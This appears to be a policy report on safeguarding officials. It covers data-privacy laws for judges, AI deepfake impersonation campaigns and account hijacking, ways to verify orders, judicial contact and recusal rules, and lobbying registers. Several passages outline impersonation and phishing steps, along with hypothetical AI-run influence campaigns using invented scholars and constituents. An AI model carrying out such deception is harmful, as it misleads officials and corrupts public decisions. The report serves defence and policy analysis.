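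On 12 August 2026, Justice Pierre-Louis (2026) wrote for a unanimous court in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that officials can recover actual damages without proving fault. In 2022 the legislature had deleted the wording about a company's state of mind, and the court declined to restore it. The ruling makes lawsuits easier to win, but it also rules out the reading the federal judge had relied on. First Amendment experts told Law360, in *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*, that the decision had probably doomed the law. Baranauckas (2026) reports in *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* that in September the Third Circuit let the parties continue gathering evidence while it considered the appeal. The case was still open in late October.

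By then another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had struck down West Virginia's version. That law allowed officials to sue a company without first asking it to remove anything, and without showing that the company knew it was acting unlawfully. Smalley (2026) reports in *Court strikes down West Virginia law* that the judges considered the law notably different from similar laws in more than a dozen other states. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether New Jersey's law will stand, since that law gives companies notice and time to comply.

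Ciolli argues that such laws regulate a trade in data and should not face strict First Amendment scrutiny. The trial judges in New Jersey and West Virginia disagreed and treated the laws as restrictions on speech. If that view prevails, the federal Act looks more likely to survive a challenge than New Jersey's law, because a company has to pay only if it has knowingly defied a court order, but this also makes the Act a weaker deterrent.

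### Legislators and military officers

Neither the federal Act nor New Jersey's law covers legislators or military officers as such. In 2023 the US Senate considered an amendment that would have given members of Congress a takedown right modelled on the judges'. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that the amendment would significantly burden reporting.

In June 2025 a man disguised as a police officer shot two Minnesota legislators and their spouses at their homes. He killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House, and her husband. Investigators found notebooks in which he had listed people-search websites. Some states, including North Dakota and New Mexico, responded by removing legislators' home addresses from official websites. That is quick to do, but the addresses remain in property records, voter files and data brokers' databases.

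General privacy laws may protect legislators and officers better. From January 2027, Delaware will prohibit most sales of sensitive data, including financial information, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). New Jersey's broader data-broker law, which took effect in June 2026, also bans sales of sensitive data. However, *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* (Grande, 2026) reports complaints that the law is unclear. Such a ban protects a colonel without requiring her to tell every broker her rank, and it can also cover the financial and medical details most useful to a blackmailer.

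### What the public still needs to see

Many of the records that help an attacker also help the public catch a corrupt official. If a litigant paid a judge twice the market value for her holiday home, the deed would show the seller, the buyer, the price and the address. A reporter needs the names and the price to expose the deal, but rarely needs to print the address. If the county hid the whole deed to protect the judge, it would also hide the payment.

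A New Jersey case shows how a narrower rule can work. A journalist learned from voting records that the police director of New Brunswick lived in Cape May, at the far end of the state, and wanted to publish his street address. The state's supreme court ruled against the journalist in June 2025. He could still report the town, which was enough for residents to judge whether the director lived too far away. In an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the federal judge who upheld Daniel's Law similarly found that the public does not need home addresses and unpublished phone numbers for oversight.

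Before publishing a judge's financial disclosure report, the federal judiciary can redact details that could endanger the judge or her family.

The federal Anderl Act handles judges' relatives less well. It lets a judge ask for the removal of information about where her spouse works, including the employer's name. CNN's Tierney Sneed reported that court watchdogs feared this would make ethics problems harder to find, since a spouse's employer may have an interest in the judge's cases. The Act exempts news stories and other speech on matters of public concern, but that mainly helps reporters who already know about the job, because the database entry they would otherwise find may have been removed. Congress could reduce the problem by keeping the employer's name public and protecting only the workplace address, working hours and route to work.

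## Faked messages from officials and how to verify real ones

Personal data about an official also shows whom she trusts, and an attacker can use it to contact her while posing as one of those people. Impostors did this by letter and telephone long before AI. Voice-cloning software, which learns to imitate a person from recordings, now lets them speak in a voice she knows. Speeches and interviews provide plenty of recordings of senior officials.

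### The campaign the FBI described

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April. Many of their targets were current or former senior officials themselves. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), an update from December, dated the activity back to 2023 and said that the impostors had also posed as members of Congress. The two notices describe an attack in four steps:

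1. The target receives a text, or an AI-generated voice message, that claims to come from a senior official. The impostor chats briefly about a subject the target knows well.
2. Almost immediately, the impostor suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram.
3. The impostor then tries to get into the target's accounts. He may send a link to the "new platform" that leads to a password-stealing page, or ask for a login code that lets him copy the target's contact list. Some impostors also ask for money, a passport scan or an introduction, and hold out the prospect of a meeting with the president or a seat on a company board.
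4. The impostor writes to people on the stolen list. He poses as the last victim, or as someone the new target would expect to hear from, according to a footnote quoted in CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials*.

AI mostly helps with the first step, since the rest is ordinary fraud. Moving to an encrypted app can make a conversation feel more official, but encryption only stops outsiders from reading messages on the way and doesn't establish who is typing.

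The FBI's notices describe attempts to steal information, access and money, not attempts to change a vote or an order. But someone who can pass as a cabinet secretary long enough to get a login code could also ask the target for a particular decision.

### Rubio, Cardin and the AI policy experts

In mid-2025, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor by text, Signal and voicemail. The Associated Press article *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* quotes an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The State Department did not explain how the recipients recognized the messages as fake. Two months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported a similar case involving Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Someone who seemed to have the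 contacts from her personal phone called elected officials and executives from a different number, and some of them heard a voice like hers.

In September 2024, an impostor posed as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, on a Zoom call with Senator Ben Cardin. Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had been invited to the call by email. The man on the screen looked and sounded like Kuleba, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Cardin grew suspicious when the impostor asked out-of-character questions about the coming US election and pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it, and the State Department confirmed that it was a fake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle*.

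The caller probably wanted an embarrassing quote. A Senate security notice, reported in Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, said he was likely trying to bait the senator into commenting on a candidate. Kuleba blamed Russian pranksters, while people briefed on the investigation thought the Russian government could be responsible. In 2018 someone posing as a Latvian diplomat had tried to arrange a phone call between Senator Jeanne Shaheen and Latvia's foreign minister, so the approach predates this technology. AI added a convincing face and voice, but the caller still asked questions that Kuleba was unlikely to ask. A more patient impostor might have kept to ordinary ones.

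In 2026 a China-aligned group targeted people who advise on policy. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, covers the July campaigns of the group, which Proofpoint tracks as TA419. That month the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee. Like the fake recruiters who approach officials on LinkedIn, it began with a flattering offer, either a seat on an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or a part in writing a Senate report.

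The first email contained no malicious link, so a filter had little to detect. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake OneDrive page, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as the victim typed them, then captured the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. The second login factor gave no protection even though it worked as designed. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Proofpoint recommends passkeys instead. A passkey is a login credential that works only on the genuine website, so a fake page cannot pass it on.

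The group targeted fewer than ten people. One of them, former White House official Alex Engler, told Reuters that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and learned that it was fake (Reuters, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*).

Both Cardin and Engler noticed something odd and then checked with someone else. Their cases are not evidence that officials usually catch impostors, because a successful impostor may never be discovered. Few public cases involve judges. CaraComp's *Broward Judge Deepfake* (2026), a blog post by a face-recognition vendor, reports that a Florida judge could be suspended for 30 days and have to pay $10,000 over a faked phone recording the judge shared. That case did not involve an impostor contacting the court.

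### When the message comes from the real account

An attacker who takes over a colleague's account doesn't need to clone anything. In March 2026 the FBI and CISA reported that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of messaging accounts worldwide. The targets included officials, military personnel and political figures. According to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), the hackers posed as the app's support service. They tricked some victims into linking the hackers' device to the account, after which both the hackers and the victim could read and send messages. They persuaded others to hand over a PIN and a verification code, then locked them out of their accounts.

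By June the hackers were also asking for the key to a victim's message backups, which would let them read old conversations. According to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), the key stays valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the victim has to generate a new key.

The same trick worked on German politicians. Der Spiegel reported that attackers had compromised about 300 Signal accounts in political circles, according to SecurityWeek's *Germany Suspects Russia Is Behind Signal Phishing That Targeted Top Officials*. One reportedly belonged to Julia Klöckner, president of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. heise online's *Signal phishing warning* notes that she is one of her party's leaders and that the party uses Signal groups that include the chancellor. Her spokesperson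 would neither confirm nor deny the report.

The investigative newsroom CORRECTIV found that after attackers took over the account of Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, some of his contacts received a link to a fake WhatsApp invitation. They had good reason to trust the link because it came from his own account.

### Can anyone hear the difference?

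The FBI's advice on spotting fakes is hard to apply. The FBI tells people to look for distorted hands and listen for odd word choice or lag, but it also says a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one.

CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) reports a claim by Doppel, a company that sells protection against such attacks, that only 8% of people in a test realised an AI agent was calling them. Doppel benefits from a low figure. The test also differs from the task an officer faces, because she has to judge whether a familiar voice really belongs to her commander. Someone who knows the commander well might do better than Doppel's participants, or might be less suspicious because the voice is familiar.

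Deepfake detectors are programs trained on real and fake recordings to tell them apart. They can pick up traces that people miss, but a detector that does well on known fakes may still do poorly on audio from a new voice generator or a poor phone line. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the Associated Press in 2025 that "right now the generators are getting the upper hand".

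Even an accurate detector of fake calls raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake calls and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and that 10 of every 1,000 calls to a ministry are fake. It will flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine calls, so fewer than one in six flagged calls will be fake. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. They can reasonably use a detector to prompt a second check, but they shouldn't rely on it to decide whether an order is real.

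### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The simplest check is out-of-band verification, which means confirming a message through a second channel that the sender did not supply. The FBI advises people to find the supposed sender's number independently and call it. But a busy person may use a contact the impostor provides. In a fraud that US prosecutors put at $129 million, a fake chief executive told employees to speak to outside lawyers about a confidential payment, and an accomplice allegedly played the lawyers. ITPro's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* describes a script designed to stop victims from talking to colleagues. In the military, a lieutenant may also be reluctant to call a general to check that a message is really his. Commanders can easily fix this by telling their staff in advance to call back.

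Code words are a quicker way to verify a message. The FBI suggests that families agree on one, and Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* reports that some officials recommend them for teams. But a code word becomes useless once an impostor hears it, and an attacker with access to old messages can search for it. Armed forces have long used a stronger version in which each challenge has a different reply, used only once.

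Digital signatures protect written orders. The sender's device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one word has changed. A valid signature on a general's order proves that someone used the general's key, but not that the general did so, or did so willingly. Signatures also help only if staff refuse unsigned orders, since an impostor will otherwise send an order without one.

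Governments can build these checks into their own messaging systems. Germany, France, Belgium and Poland are adopting such systems, which, according to Lawfare, reduce the possible attackers from everyone on the internet to everyone in government. That would make fake support messages much harder to send. A government-run system offers less protection if the government itself is the threat, because whoever controls the accounts could create a false account or lock out an officer who objects.

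Legislators are harder to move onto one system because they also have to talk to constituents, party colleagues and journalists. Klöckner has urged members of the Bundestag to use Wire, a messenger certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency, according to heise online's *Digital Sovereignty*. She can only recommend it because German legislators have a free mandate, meaning nobody may instruct them how to do their job. According to heise online's *Signal attacks*, this mandate limits parliament's control of their technology.

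Senior officials can also undermine the rules by ignoring them. Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending nonpublic information over Signal from his personal phone. When the real secretary does business this way, his subordinates can no longer treat a Signal message from a private phone as suspicious.

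Provenance marks, which record where a photo, video or sound file came from, are the least useful of these defences against a live call. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed history to the file, and some AI generators add a hidden watermark. A forger can choose a tool that adds neither, and copying or re-recording a file can remove the signed history. Most genuine recordings also lack a mark, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a recording is fake.

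### A voice order at two in the morning

Suppose a captain on night duty at a barracks near the capital gets a voice message from her brigade commander. He says there is trouble in the city and her troops must stay in barracks whatever they hear. He tells her not to call headquarters because its lines are no longer safe.

| Check | Impostor using a new number | Attacker inside the commander's Signal account |
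|---|---|---|
| Listening for flaws in the voice | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Looking at the number or account | Works unless the number is spoofed | Fails |
| Replying in the same chat | Reaches the impostor | Reaches the attacker |
| Ringing the number on the duty roster | Works | Works over the phone network, but not through Signal |
| Asking for a reply agreed in person | Works | Works unless someone wrote it in a chat |
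| Requiring a signed order on the official system | Works | Works unless the attacker also has the signing key |

If the impostor uses a new number, the captain can find out whether the order is real with one call to the commander's home. A hijacked account is more dangerous because the message appears in a chat she and the commander have used for months, and the attacker may have read enough of it to copy the commander's habits. She will see no reason to check unless a rule requires her to confirm every order of this kind, even those that look normal. The instruction not to call headquarters should worry her most, because that call would expose the fraud.

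The officer also needs a rule for when her commander doesn't answer. She could keep to her last confirmed orders and call the next officer up the chain. In a real attack, the delay could kill people, so an army might let her act at once on an order to take shelter but not on one to ignore her headquarters. If the commander answers and confirms the order, she knows it is authentic, but whether she must obey it depends on whether it is lawful.

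### When a real message is dismissed as fake

As deepfakes become better known, real evidence becomes easier to deny. A legislator recorded taking a bribe can say that AI made the recording. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Michael Kaiser, whose organisation provides cybersecurity help to political campaigns, told CBS News that people question everything when they can't tell what's legitimate.

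Digital signatures make it harder for an official to disown a message she signed, but she would be unlikely to sign one about a bribe. For unsigned material, investigators can examine the original file and the device that made it, compare phone records and question whoever was in the room. An AI detector's result is weak evidence of whether a file is real or fake, and if it wrongly flags a real file, a corrupt official could cite the result to reporters to discredit the evidence.

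The FBI and its partner agency CISA advise users to set sensitive messages to delete themselves where record-keeping rules allow it. This limits what a hijacker can read, but it also removes evidence of what an official said, which makes a real message easier to deny. In the Hegseth inquiry, the inspector general had to rely on The Atlantic's published transcript of the Signal chat.

An officer can also use the possibility of a fake as an excuse to disobey a real order. If the government orders a captain to send her troops to protect parliament, she can keep them in barracks and later claim that she thought the order was a deepfake. Someone planning a coup could make that excuse plausible by sending a few obvious fakes the day before. A log of verification calls would help a court judge her claim, because an officer who honestly doubted the order would have tried to confirm it.

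## Contact rules and recusal for judges

A judge who verifies a message knows who sent it, but the sender may still have no right to contact her about a case she is deciding. Courts restrict who may talk to a judge about a case and require her to withdraw if she has too much at stake in it.

### What Rule 2.9 bans

The main American contact rule is Rule 2.9 of the Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template written by the American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation. The code binds nobody until a court system adopts it. *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (Duncan, 2017), a paper by a federal appeals judge, reports that most states have adopted the rule or something close to it. Federal judges below the Supreme Court have a code with nearly the same wording.

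A judge may not "initiate, permit, or consider" ex parte communications about a case that is before a court or likely to come before one. The ban covers even accidental contact, and it applies to contact with anyone, including law professors and members of the public. Judge Duncan once shared a hotel lift with three lawyers who were discussing the questions her panel might ask them that day. When court opened, she announced what had happened and asked whether any party was concerned.

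The rule has five exceptions. A judge may:

- deal with scheduling, administration or an emergency, if this gives neither side an advantage and she promptly tells the other side
- get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, if the parties know whom she is asking and about what, and can respond
- consult court staff and other judges, as long as she makes up her own mind
- talk to each side separately about a settlement, if both agree
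- hear one side alone where a law expressly allows it, as with search warrants and wiretaps.

The exception for warrants matters most for abuses of power. Police can't invite a suspect to argue against a wiretap, so the judge hears only from the government.

Rule 2.9 also bars judges from investigating facts themselves. They may use only the evidence the parties present and facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the date of an election. A comment added in 2007 extends the ban to electronic sources, as the American Judicature Society (2012) explained, so a judge may not look up a defendant on social media. The National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* suggests that a chatbot's answer could arguably break the rule too.

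If a judge receives an improper message about the substance of a case, she must promptly tell the parties what it contained and let them respond. She must also supervise her staff so that nobody can get around the rule by talking to her clerk. In 2017, New York's judicial conduct commission publicly admonished a judge who had received unsolicited claims that a defendant had violated an order of protection. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Ex Parte Communications*, he kept the messages to himself and repeated the claims as fact at a pre-trial conference.

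### Why the other side has to hear it

When arguments are made openly and the other side has a right to reply, the opposing lawyer has time to check each claim and a reason to do so, because a client's money or freedom is at stake. The judge then doesn't have to spot every error herself. This protection is weaker when one side has a bad lawyer or none, and the argument for it is based on how courts work rather than on experimental results.

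German criminal courts divide the work differently, because the code of criminal procedure requires judges to look into everything relevant to the decision, whether or not the parties ask. The presiding judge reads the case file before the trial and leads the questioning. But the court may base its verdict only on what came out at the hearing, and the constitution guarantees everyone the right to be heard. Both systems therefore let the parties answer the evidence that decides a case. German judges are better placed to find something both sides missed, but anyone who gets misleading material into the file can reach them before the defence has answered it in court.

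### When a judge must step aside

The federal recusal statute, 28 U.S.C. 455, requires a judge to withdraw from any case in which her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". She must also withdraw in certain listed situations, including when she has a personal bias towards a party, when she worked on the matter as a lawyer, and when she, her spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in a party, "however small". One share is enough, though a stake in an ordinary mutual fund is not. Once the judge has disclosed the problem, the parties can waive the general ground but not the listed ones.

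The Constitution sets a minimum standard for recusal that applies to state judges as well. The leading case is *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies for ruining his business. Before the appeal reached the state's supreme court, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million helping Brent Benjamin win a seat on it. He gave $1,000 to Benjamin's campaign and almost $2.5 million to a group that opposed Benjamin's rival, and spent the rest on his own advertising and mailings. Benjamin won, refused to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

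The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Benjamin should have stepped aside. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, did not find that Benjamin was actually biased. He asked whether someone with a personal stake in the case had a "significant and disproportionate influence" in putting the judge on it, by raising funds or directing the judge's campaign while the case was pending or imminent. To assess that influence, courts should compare the contribution with the campaign's total funds and with all spending in the election, and consider the contribution's apparent effect on the election result. Blankenship had spent three times as much as Benjamin's own committee.

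Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, listed 40 questions that the test left open, including how much money is too much. He expected the test to encourage groundless accusations of bias. When the West Virginia court reheard the appeal without Benjamin, it ruled for Massey again.

The *Caperton* test relies heavily on how much money was spent, so it could be a poor guide to campaigns run with AI. If software can provide the help that Blankenship spent $3 million on for a few thousand dollars, a litigant could help a judge just as much without spending the large sum that made *Caperton* stand out.

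In the lower US federal courts, a judge usually rules on a party's motion to remove her from a case, although a higher court can review her decision. In German criminal cases, the judge's court decides without her. Each US Supreme Court justice decides alone whether to step aside, and no court can review that decision.

The Supreme Court adopted its first written ethics code in November 2023, but the code has no procedure for applying its recusal standards to a particular case. The justices reportedly couldn't agree on one, according to *Lessons from the States for Promoting Procedural Regularity* (Lazarus, 2026). Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson wanted an enforcement mechanism that drew on other federal judges. Justices Gorsuch and Alito, at least, thought any oversight would undermine the justices' independence.

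Justices don't have to explain a withdrawal either. In 2025 Justice Barrett withdrew from a case about religious charter schools without giving a reason, and the remaining justices split 4–4, which left the lower court's judgment in place. Nobody replaces a justice who withdraws, so someone who creates a reason for a justice to withdraw may gain as much as someone who changes a vote.

### How well judges follow the recusal rules

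In 2021 the Wall Street Journal compared judges' financial disclosures with their cases and found that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock, according to the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*. About two-thirds of federal district judges disclosed individual stocks, and nearly one in five of those had heard at least one such case, according to WisBlawg (2021), a University of Wisconsin law blog. Fix the Court's *Financial Disclosure Tidbits* (2025) puts the newspaper's final total at about 150 judges and more than 1,000 cases.

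The judges' explanations mostly point to carelessness. The ABA Journal (2022) lists faulty internal procedures, ignorance of the rule on spouses' holdings and a mistaken belief that accounts run by a money manager didn't count. About two-thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest, according to The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases*. That alone doesn't show bias, because large companies may win just as often before judges who own none of their stock.

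Congress responded with the *Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act* (2022). Federal judges must now report their stock trades, and the courts' administrative office must post their financial reports in a searchable database within 90 days of the filing deadline. The Act makes conflicts easier to find but doesn't change when a judge has to withdraw.

By the day after the August 2026 posting deadline, the database held 49.6% of the disclosure reports due, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Fix the Court's *The Judiciary Posted Only Half of the Required Disclosures* (2026). Fix the Court, an advocacy group, notes that 5 to 10% of judges get extensions. The figures measure how quickly the courts publish reports, not whether fewer judges now hear cases involving companies whose stock they own.

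The Supreme Court has begun to automate its checks for conflicts of interest. In January 2026 Justice Alito withdrew from a Louisiana oil case days before argument because he owned stock in a company that had been a party, as Guillén (2026) reports in *Supreme Court steps up recusal checks after Alito near-miss*. A month later the Court announced conflict-checking software, and it now requires companies to give their stock ticker symbols in filings. The software should catch shares that a justice has forgotten owning, but it won't detect conflicts that arise from a friendship or a promised job.

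### The judges who went to economics camp

Contact and recusal rules apply to particular cases. Trying to change how a judge thinks in general is legal, and it can affect every case she hears afterwards.

From 1976 to 1998, the academic Law and Economics Center ran a two-week economics course for US federal judges. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of it. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. They learned to weigh costs and benefits. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended.

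In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) measured how judges' decisions changed after the course, using about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards. They compared the change in each judge's decisions with the decisions of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign most cases at random, so the two groups should have faced similar cases. The course was often full and took judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

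| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental regulators | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been shifting |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up about 6 percentage points | An earlier trend may explain part of it |
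| Length of sentences | Up about 20% | Depends more on the statistical method |

The course hardly dealt with criminal law, so the sentencing result suggests that judges applied its lessons to new subjects. Prison rates rose less for drug crimes, and that rise was not statistically significant, which fits Friedman's view that drugs should be legal. But the lectures may not explain everything, because the centre also kept in touch with judges by post and invited them to later events. The contacts judges made may have influenced which clerks they hired.

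Unlike the AI persuasion experiments, the study looked at serving judges making real decisions. It shows that lawful persuasion outside any case can probably change how judges rule. Rule 2.9 did not cover the course, because nobody was discussing a pending case. The study doesn't show that a chatbot could have the same effect without the hotel, the famous teachers and two weeks of the judges' attention.

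### Letters, articles, online friends and briefs

A judge has to decide whether a governor may extend his emergency powers, and the governor's allies have AI tools and a file of her past rulings. They can send her letters, publish articles for her to find, befriend her online or file briefs in the case.

The contact rules clearly cover private letters about the case. In 2017 an advocacy group sent thousands of emails to the judges of Duncan's court, urging them to reinstate President Trump's travel ban. The court's technical staff built a filter, and the clerk of court notified all the parties. AI-written letters, each with its own wording and sender, would be harder to filter.

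The duty to disclose is narrower than the ban. In *Opinion 25-17* (2025), the New York courts' advisory committee considered whether a judge who had received several letters from a criminal defendant had to disclose them to the lawyers in the case. It concluded that the judge must disclose letters with substantive information, such as claims about disputed facts or arguments about the merits. The judge alone decides which letters are substantive. Under the committee's earlier opinions, a judge need not report a letter she never opened, or one that gives an outsider's view on the outcome but no relevant facts.

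On that reasoning, a judge would have to share a letter claiming that armed men are gathering in the writer's town, and the parties could then show that the claim was false. But the judge would not have to share five hundred letters from invented residents who say only that they are frightened and hope the governor wins, because each letter is harmless enough on its own and the opinion doesn't deal with coordinated campaigns. A judge who noticed the pattern could still disclose it. As another defence, Arizona lets staff screen written messages so that the judge never has to read them.

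Contact rules are harder to apply to articles. When a law professor sent Duncan a draft critical of the travel ban, she forwarded it to her clerk of court and warned him that the case would probably come before her. But an article on a public website isn't addressed to any judge. The notes to Maine's version of the rule, in *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.9*, confirm that judges may consult law reviews and other legal writing in their research. The governor's allies could publish a dozen articles under invented scholars' names, using phrases from the judge's own opinions so that her clerk's searches find them. She couldn't recognise this as contact. The losing side can attack an article on appeal if she cites it, but nobody can answer one that only shapes her thinking. She could reduce the risk by telling the parties about any outside article that influences her and letting them reply.

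An online friend who argues to a judge about a pending case breaks the contact rules, whoever is behind the account. Judges don't always have to disclose smaller attempts to influence them. In the New York courts' *Opinion 25-37* (2025), a judge's friend brought up a pending case and asked, "Can you just sign the thing?" The judge didn't have to disclose this, because the friend offered no facts or arguments.

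An AI persona could influence a judge without mentioning her case. Duncan advises judges not to befriend, on social media, lawyers, litigants or others with an interest in a case, but a persona posing as a retired history teacher would have no visible interest in one. It could chat with the judge for months about emergencies that got worse because courts interfered. Rule 2.9 doesn't cover such general conversation, just as it doesn't cover the economics course. The judges on that course knew who was teaching them, but this judge wouldn't know she had anything to report.

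Friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court, are lawful because both sides can read and answer them. AI could strain that arrangement by helping outsiders file many more briefs. An opponent who can answer five may not manage two hundred, and the judge may take two hundred as a sign of broad agreement. The Supreme Court requires outside groups to name anyone else who paid for their brief, but if a brief costs almost nothing to write, there may be no payment to report. Courts can limit the number or length of briefs, at the risk of turning away someone with something new to say.

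A brief can also lead a judge to withdraw from a case. Justice Gorsuch withdrew from an environmental case in December 2024 after members of Congress pointed out that a former client's company had filed a brief in it. He gave no reason, so Lazarus could only speculate about the connection. Federal appeals courts may reject a brief that would force a judge to withdraw, which lets them stop a litigant from removing a judge by having the judge's friend file a brief.

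## Lobbying disclosure and citizens' right to reach lawmakers

Courts make outsiders put their arguments in briefs that both sides can read. Legislatures have no such rule, so a lobbyist can tell a senator almost anything in private. Many democracies rely instead on lobbying registers, which are public records of the people paid to influence government. Lobbyists can still make bad arguments, but a register helps rivals, reporters and voters find out who made them, so that they can answer them or ask why the legislator accepted them.

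### Who has to register

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as someone a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, unless lobbying takes up less than 20% of their time for that client over three months. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), a yearly audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, gives the income and spending thresholds for registration. A lobbying firm must register for a client if it earns or expects to earn more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying that quarter.

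The EU, the UK and Ireland draw the line elsewhere.

| Register | Who reports | What becomes public | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Firms and employers of lobbyists above the thresholds | Quarterly: client, lobbyists, issues, chambers of Congress lobbied, income or expenses | Names of the legislators contacted; campaigns that get the public to write |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations and self-employed people who try to influence EU policy, whatever they spend | At least yearly: clients, budget, laws of interest. Members of the European Parliament publish their scheduled meetings | Citizens acting alone, churches, political parties, governments, unplanned meetings |
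| United Kingdom | Consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client | Quarterly: clients' names | Companies' own lobbyists; all contact with ordinary members of parliament |
| Ireland | Employers with more than ten staff, advocacy groups with any staff, paid consultants, anyone lobbying on land zoning | Every four months: officials contacted, subject, intended result, methods | Most small firms; people's private affairs |

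A company could set up an AI agent to email every member of a legislature about a bill and answer their replies. Lobbyists and advocacy groups already use agents in their dealings with Congress, according to Keeping Pace, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, which helps legislatures modernise.

Under the US Act, the agent cannot be a lobbyist because it is not an individual. The employee who runs it might be one, since each email could count as his contact. But if the agent does the research and writing, he may spend only a few hours a week on the campaign and fall below the 20% threshold. The campaign may also cost less than the $16,000 quarterly threshold. Both thresholds are based on effort as a rough measure of influence, and AI makes that measure less reliable.

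Ireland's law would probably cover the company if it has more than ten employees, because the law applies to people who manage or direct lobbying messages as well as those who write them. The EU register would also cover it, since it sets no minimum for hours or money. The British register would not, because the emails go to members of parliament. Congress could close the gap in American law by counting how many contacts an organisation makes, however little time its staff spend on them.

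### One bill's footprint

A register is organised by lobbyist. A legislative footprint is organised by bill, and records who contacted lawmakers about it and what they submitted.

The first draft of a bill might let a government extend a state of emergency for 60 days only if a judge approves each extension, while the final version drops the judge's approval. A full legislative footprint would show that the committee's lead member met an association of security contractors on 12 March, that two days later the association sent her an amendment removing the approval requirement, and that the committee adopted it word for word in April. A voter could then ask the member why she agreed to the change.

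American filings would show that the association paid a firm to lobby the House that quarter. They might give the bill's number but would not name the member or include the amendment. An Irish filing would name her and state the result the association wanted, but the four-monthly deadline might fall after the vote. In the European Parliament, the lead member on a bill must attach to the report a list of the people and organisations that gave input, but the list doesn't have to include what they sent.

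If the association had instead sent 500 letters from invented constituents, none of these records would contain the letters. Ireland comes closest, because it asks organisations whether they ran a campaign to get supporters to write to officials.

### How well disclosure works

GAO's auditors checked 101 quarterly reports from 2024 and 2025 against the lobbyists' own documents. They estimate that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of all quarterly reports. About 22% of reports may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government job, and 7% of the separate reports on political donations omitted at least one donation. Officials in Congress referred 12,391 missing filings from the past ten years to federal prosecutors, and lobbyists have since supplied about 46% of them. Many of the remaining cases involve people who have left the firm.

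These figures cover only people who registered. The law doesn't require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered, so the audit cannot show how much lobbying goes unreported.

There is less evidence on whether disclosure changes anyone's conduct. Patrick Flavin (2015), in *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States*, found that states with stricter lobbying rules gave more equal weight to the opinions of richer and poorer citizens. However, states that already treat citizens more equally may be more willing to pass strict rules.

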